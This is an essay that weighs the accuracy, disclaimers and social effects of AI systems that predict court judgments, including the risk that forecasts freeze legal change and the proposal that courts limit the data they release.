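Some of these papers begin much more hopefully than they end. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that prediction models could help judges and clerks prioritise cases and "drastically shorten the backlog" in places such as India and Brazil. Nigam and colleagues write that judgment prediction could transform legal systems by improving efficiency, transparency and access to justice, and that courts could add systems like theirs to existing ones. Yang and colleagues make no such claims and treat prediction mainly as a way to improve how AI searches legal sources.

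Researchers can hope for a use and warn against it today without contradicting themselves. A medical researcher may hope that a compound will cure a disease and still tell patients not to take it before the trials. But this defence works only if the research is a step towards the promised use, and here the connection is weak.

When Nigam and colleagues gave their model only the facts of a case, it correctly predicted the result 51% to 54% of the time, depending on the set of cases. Adding statutes and precedents lowered both figures slightly. The best result, 67%, came from giving the model summaries of the judgment, but the prompt for those summaries asked for the court's ruling, which isn't available before a case is decided.

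Niklaus and colleagues removed about 40% of the judgments they had gathered for the Swiss collection because the outcome was not a clear approval or dismissal. Many of these appeals had failed on formal grounds. A clerk sorting new appeals would have to deal with such cases too. On the remaining German-language cases, the best model was right 77% of the time, while always answering "dismissed" would have been right 80% of the time. The model was much better at finding successful appeals, so it might help a clerk decide what to read first, but the study did not test whether it would shorten a backlog.

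These figures are more informative than the disclaimer "not legal advice". A court or litigant who read that the system was right about half the time when it had only the facts would understand why they should not rely on it.

### What a disclaimer can do once the code is public

All four papers link to a public code repository. A developer could download one of these systems and offer it to tenants through a website that leaves out the warning in the ethics statement, and the researchers might never hear about it.

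A disclaimer can still inform a careful buyer, and it weakens any claim by a vendor that nobody had warned of the risks. It may also affect a developer's duties under the EU's AI Act, which depend partly on the purpose the developer intended. Researchers could enforce a licence that prohibited use in live cases, but only if they found out about a breach.

Kapoor and colleagues describe how commercial vendors sell predictive tools on the promise of full automation. When the tools perform badly, the vendors point to similar warnings in the fine print that the tools should not be used on their own. Researchers who give their code away make no such promise, but a company that copies the code can also copy the disclaimer.

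Keeping the code and data private would make errors harder to find. Santosh and colleagues could find the paragraph-number problem because other researchers had released their collection of cases. Secrecy would have kept others from checking the inflated scores and done little to stop a company with enough money from building its own system.

A more basic weakness of the request for human oversight is that none of the four teams tested such oversight. Nigam and colleagues had legal experts rate the system's written explanations, and those based on the facts alone averaged about 4.5 out of 10. This shows that experts can recognise a poor explanation when asked to grade it, but it is much weaker evidence that a busy lawyer would notice a wrong prediction supported by a good explanation.

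### A limit on the role of predictions

Kapoor and colleagues argue that systems that predict judgments should not make decisions or give final recommendations to a decision-maker. They would accept a well-tested system that warns a lawyer when a brief has features that tend to go with bad results, because the lawyer can ignore the warning.

Kapoor and colleagues also see room for narrow checks on documents. The US Social Security Administration uses a simple program to look for flaws in benefits decisions, such as a refusal that doesn't address a medical problem the applicant had raised. Such a refusal would almost certainly be sent back on appeal. The program needs only the claim and the decision to find this flaw, and a person can confirm it by reading both. Kapoor and colleagues suggest similar checks for patent applications, more than 86% of which receive at least one initial rejection.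 Even for these uses, they want the software only to advise both sides in a dispute, with a thorough appeals process in place.

Much of their case rests on evidence that could change. In early 2024, they could point to low accuracy in the few studies that made real forecasts, but models have improved greatly since then. Their argument about missing information will last longer, because no model can read testimony that a witness has yet to give. The benefits program, by contrast, has all the information it needs.

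The phrase "final recommendations" also does not cover predictions shown to a judge earlier in a case. If she sees "70% likely to fail" before opening the file, the number could sway her even though it is not a recommendation.

### Freedom to study prediction

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras, who both worked on the 2016 Strasbourg study, are more worried about restricting research. In *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* (2021), they emphasise academic freedom and how widely legal and ethical norms vary around the world. They also warn against moralism, which here means treating contested moral views as limits on what others may study.

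The field's history gives good support to the argument from academic freedom. Academic researchers discovered how much of the early systems' accuracy came from text written after the decision, and they could not have done so without building prediction systems themselves. The French ban on profiling judges, which has no exception for research, shows how a broad restriction can hinder such work. The argument is weaker for releasing a finished system. Academic freedom protects a study of how courts decide, but it gives nobody a right to have a court use the result, and public code makes it hard to separate research from use in court.

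Mahari and colleagues think judgment prediction is generally unsuited to real use, partly because biased judgments would harm the litigants and could undermine trust in the courts. But they make a possible exception for low-stakes disputes that might otherwise never reach a court. Suppose a landlord keeps £200 of a tenant's deposit. Suing would cost the tenant a fee and a day's wages, so she doesn't sue. If an online service predicted that a court would award her £150, and both sides accepted that figure, she would be better off even if the prediction was rough.

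This use is reasonable but subject to the selection effect, because the service would have to learn from cases brought by people who cared enough, or had enough money, to sue. £200 is also a serious loss for some tenants. The exception is easiest to defend when both sides agree to use the forecast and either can still go to court.

### Reasons and a hearing

Suppose a program could predict every employment tribunal judgment correctly. Most of the objections so far would disappear, but some would remain.

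In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) compare judgment prediction to behaviourist psychology, which studied how inputs to the mind led to outputs and ignored what happened in between. A court is supposed to be open to persuasion. The parties argue about what the facts and earlier cases mean, and the judge has to respond, whereas a predictor only has to produce the same result as the judge. Pasquale and Cashwell worry that people affected by such systems cannot understand the basis of a decision, and that widespread use could endanger the rule of law.

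Suppose the tribunal dismisses the warehouse worker's claim without a hearing because the program predicted that she would certainly lose. Even if the prediction is correct, she does not know whether she lost because she turned down a lighter job or because the tribunal believed her manager. She cannot show that the decisive point was mistaken, and an appeal court would have no reasoning to review. Neither her employer nor any other employer learns what it did right.

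Giving reasons also restrains the judge. Stiglitz draws on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's argument that someone who gives a reason commits herself to following it in similar cases. A tribunal that gives only a probability makes no such commitment, but if it writes that an employer need not wait more than six months for a worker to recover, the next worker can insist that it apply the same limit.

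One reply is that courts already decide many matters with little or no explanation, as the US Supreme Court often does in its emergency orders. Critics object to that practice too, so it is a poor example to follow in ordinary claims. Another reply is that a language model could write the reasons. But a model that writes them after making a forecast may leave out whatever led to it. A judge could check the model's reasons against the evidence and adopt them as her own, but she would then be doing most of the work the forecast was supposed to save.

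Replacing a hearing with a program's prediction would deny people who want to speak the chance to do so. A supporter of prediction could say that when the result is certain, a hearing only adds delay. This argument is most convincing when nobody disputes the claim. Courts already enter judgment against defendants who do not respond, but only after giving them a chance to speak.

This argument applies to courts but hardly to lawyers. A lawyer who tells the worker that her claim looks hopeless should explain why, but the worker can consult someone else or sue anyway. Public bodies that decide who gets legal aid fall in between. If such a body refused her application because of a forecast, the refusal could end her claim as surely as a judgment would, so the body should also give her reasons and a way to challenge them.

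### Forecasts that hold the law in place

A model learns from past rulings, so it tends to predict that courts will keep doing what they have done. If judges followed its predictions, the law could stop changing. Suppose that judges deciding on their own would uphold an old rule in 97 of 100 cases and depart from it in three. A model that always predicts "uphold" is right 97% of the time. If the judges follow it in every case, its accuracy rises to 100% and the rule never changes.

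Judges could feel this pressure even if their court had not adopted any software. Stiglitz reports that Chief Justice John Roberts said in March 2026 that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". The losing party could cite the forecast, and journalists could ask why the judge had ignored it. Nobody has measured how much this would affect judges, and it may influence them less than Roberts fears.

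The natural reply is that law is supposed to be predictable. Stiglitz notes that legal philosophers as different as H. L. A. Hart, Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz all thought that law should guide people's conduct, which it can do only if people can find out in advance what it requires. An employer who knows how long it must wait before dismissing a sick worker can follow the rule, and the worker can plan around it. Unpredictable law can also be a sign of arbitrary decisions. Criminal procedure cases were among the hardest for Stiglitz's Supreme Court model to predict, which he treats as a possible sign that discretion matters more than rules in those cases. His test covered only one term, however.

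This reply shows that courts should not change the law carelessly, but not that they should follow forecasts. Precedent already ties judges to past decisions, but through reasons. If the worker in an earlier case refused all contact with her employer and the present worker answered every letter, a judge can use that difference to explain a different result. A forecast of 97% contains no reason that she could distinguish in this way.

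A predictable result can also offer less guidance than a clear rule. An employer that learns it has a 70% chance of losing still does not know what to do differently. The employer could change one fact at a time in the model's input and see how the prediction changes, which would help, but it would still be guessing at the rule.

Lawyers who use forecasts privately do not put this pressure on judges. They can still slow legal change, by another route.

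### Cases that nobody brings

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional, after accepting "separate but equal" treatment since *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896). Thurgood Marshall, who argued for the families, doubted beforehand that a majority of the justices were ready to overrule *Plessy*. Stiglitz thinks a model trained on the Court's earlier decisions would probably have predicted defeat. If the families had given up because of such a forecast, the Court would have lost that opportunity to change the law.

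That forecast would have been wrong, so *Brown* alone does not show that accurate predictions cause harm. A simpler example does. Suppose an outdated rule would survive 95% of challenges, and 20 people a year would otherwise challenge it. If the challenges are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Now each person sees an accurate forecast of a 95% chance of losing, and 15 of the 20 give up. The chance falls to

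1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The average wait for the rule to change grows from about a year and a half to more than four years. Real challenges would not be independent, because one defeat in a high court can discourage the rest, but the wait would still grow. Every forecast was correct and everyone who gave up made a sensible choice, but all the people who go on living under the rule are worse off.

The main concern is probably ordinary cases rather than landmark ones. Stiglitz argues that courts mostly develop the law in small steps, by deciding that an earlier ruling does not cover a slightly different situation. A campaign group may pay to bring the next *Brown* even if it is forecast to lose, just as the litigants in *Brown* went ahead despite Marshall's doubts. But hardly anyone will pay to find out whether an employer must read a medical report that arrives on the day of a dismissal.

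When a case settles, the court also publishes no reasons, so others lose the guidance a ruling would have given them. Stiglitz cites Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler's finding that state courts were deciding fewer disputes over online consumer contracts, which held back the development of the law on them. That decline is evidence of what happens when cases stop reaching judgment, but it does not show that forecasting has had this effect.

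Forecasts may also change which cases reach judgment. A company with thousands of similar disputes could settle those that seem likely to produce an unfavourable precedent and fight the ones it expects to win. A worker with only one claim against the company would have strong reason to accept a good offer, although a ruling might have helped later workers. Case law would then shift in the company's favour even if every judge was fair.

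The strongest defence of predictability is that most people who drop a losing case benefit from doing so. They avoid legal costs and months of worry, and courts can spend the time on closer disputes. Better still, an employer who learns that a planned dismissal would be unlawful may not go through with it, which prevents the dispute. It would be unfair to expect the warehouse worker to lose money on a case to give lawyers a precedent that interests them.

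The process might also partly correct itself. With fewer new rulings to learn from, models would become less accurate, more people would misjudge their chances, and more cases would go to court. Stiglitz mentions this possibility but sees no guarantee that the system would stabilize at a healthy level.

The objection therefore has some merit when lawyers and litigants use the forecasts, because they decide which cases to bring. Telling lawyers to ignore an accurate forecast would be a bad remedy, since they owe their clients honest advice. A public fund for cases that raise unsettled questions would address the problem more directly, because the people who benefit from a ruling would share the cost of the case.

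### Courts' control over the data

Stiglitz concludes that the best amount of predictability lies between none and total, and proposes that courts adjust it by choosing what information to release.

The easiest way for a court to make forecasting harder is to wait longer before naming the judges who will hear a case. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. names them early, partly because its judges hoped that some parties would settle to avoid a particular panel. It could instead wait until the morning of the argument, as some other courts do. Judges would not have to work any differently. Waiting would make no difference at the Supreme Court, where everyone knows the judges in advance.

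A court could also stop naming who wrote each opinion, which would leave a model less to learn from about individual judges. Researchers have used AI to identify the likely authors of some unsigned Supreme Court opinions, but that works because the Court signs most of the others. The most drastic option is to stop publishing dissents, which would hide individual votes and prevent anyone from training a model like the one Stiglitz built. The EU's Court of Justice issues a single unsigned judgment, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court published no dissents until 1971.

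He acknowledges that the last two changes could affect the decisions themselves, since judges who must issue a single opinion may reach different compromises. Withholding the court's reasons would also make forecasting harder, but he rules it out because giving reasons is part of a court's job. A court that wanted better forecasts could use the same controls to make forecasting easier, for example by making its case files free for software to read.

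These measures are milder than the French ban because they carry no prison sentence and leave researchers free to study whatever the courts publish. But like the ban, they favour people who already know the judges. They also favour large insurers, which have their own records of thousands of claims, including settlements that never become public. If courts publish less, forecasts get worse for someone bringing a first case but hardly change for an insurer.

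Dissents and signed opinions also let the public see how judges use their power, which seems a lot to give up to make judges harder to predict. The effect would be slow too, because companies already have copies of decades of past decisions, which would remain useful until most of the judges had retired.

No one yet knows how much predictability is too much. Stiglitz offers no way to measure the right level, and a court that changed its practice would struggle to tell whether useful cases had started to return. Waiting longer to announce which judges are on a panel is the only one of his restrictions that a court could easily try for a year and then reverse.

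His proposals also deal mainly with forecasts made outside the courts, and he explicitly leaves aside judges' own use of AI. A court that hid its judges' votes from the public would still have them in its files and could use them to train a system for its judges.
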